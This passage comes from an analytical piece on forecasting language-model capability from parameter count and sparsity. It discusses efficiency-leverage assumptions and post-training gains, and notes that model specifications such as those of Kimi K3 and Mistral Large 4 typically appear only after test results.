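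The forecast avoids this by using multipliers read off the charts and holding them constant. That is more sensible than trusting the formula, but it is still an assumption. Under the Ling team's formula, efficiency leverage grows slowly with compute and would be about 8× for the 2026 model and 30× for the 2028 one, at a granularity of 12. Sparsity would then raise effective compute almost fourfold between the two models instead of twofold.

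Uncertainty about sparsity makes the forecast of size very loose but the forecast of capability only moderately so. If capability grows with the logarithm of compute, as the author assumes, an improvement of 40× instead of 20× widens the predicted gap between the 2026 and 2028 models by about a quarter (calculated). Post-training is a bigger problem for the capability forecast, because the author tries to set it aside even though it can add a lot at a fixed size, as MiniMax's 10-point gain shows.

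### How early a forecaster can know the specification

A specification is useful for forecasting only if it comes out before the test results, and it usually doesn't. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it gave the total parameter count, 2.8 trillion. Willison noted that the model was available through the company's website and API that day, so anyone could test it immediately. Moonshot promised the weights, which show the exact architecture, only for 27 July.

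Mistral Large 4 followed the same pattern. Mistral released a preview on 6 October and the open weights on 29 October. The preview scored 25.2 on the Intelligence Index and the final model 26.1, a difference of 0.9 points, according to *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*. The size line's estimate was off by 12 points.

Developers sometimes announce a model's size in advance, as xAI did for Grok-5. This can give months of warning, but the announcements rarely include the active size or the number of training tokens, and plans change before release. Forecasts based on chips and power extend years ahead, but they describe what a well-funded developer could build. They don't predict which developer will build it or how well that developer will train it.
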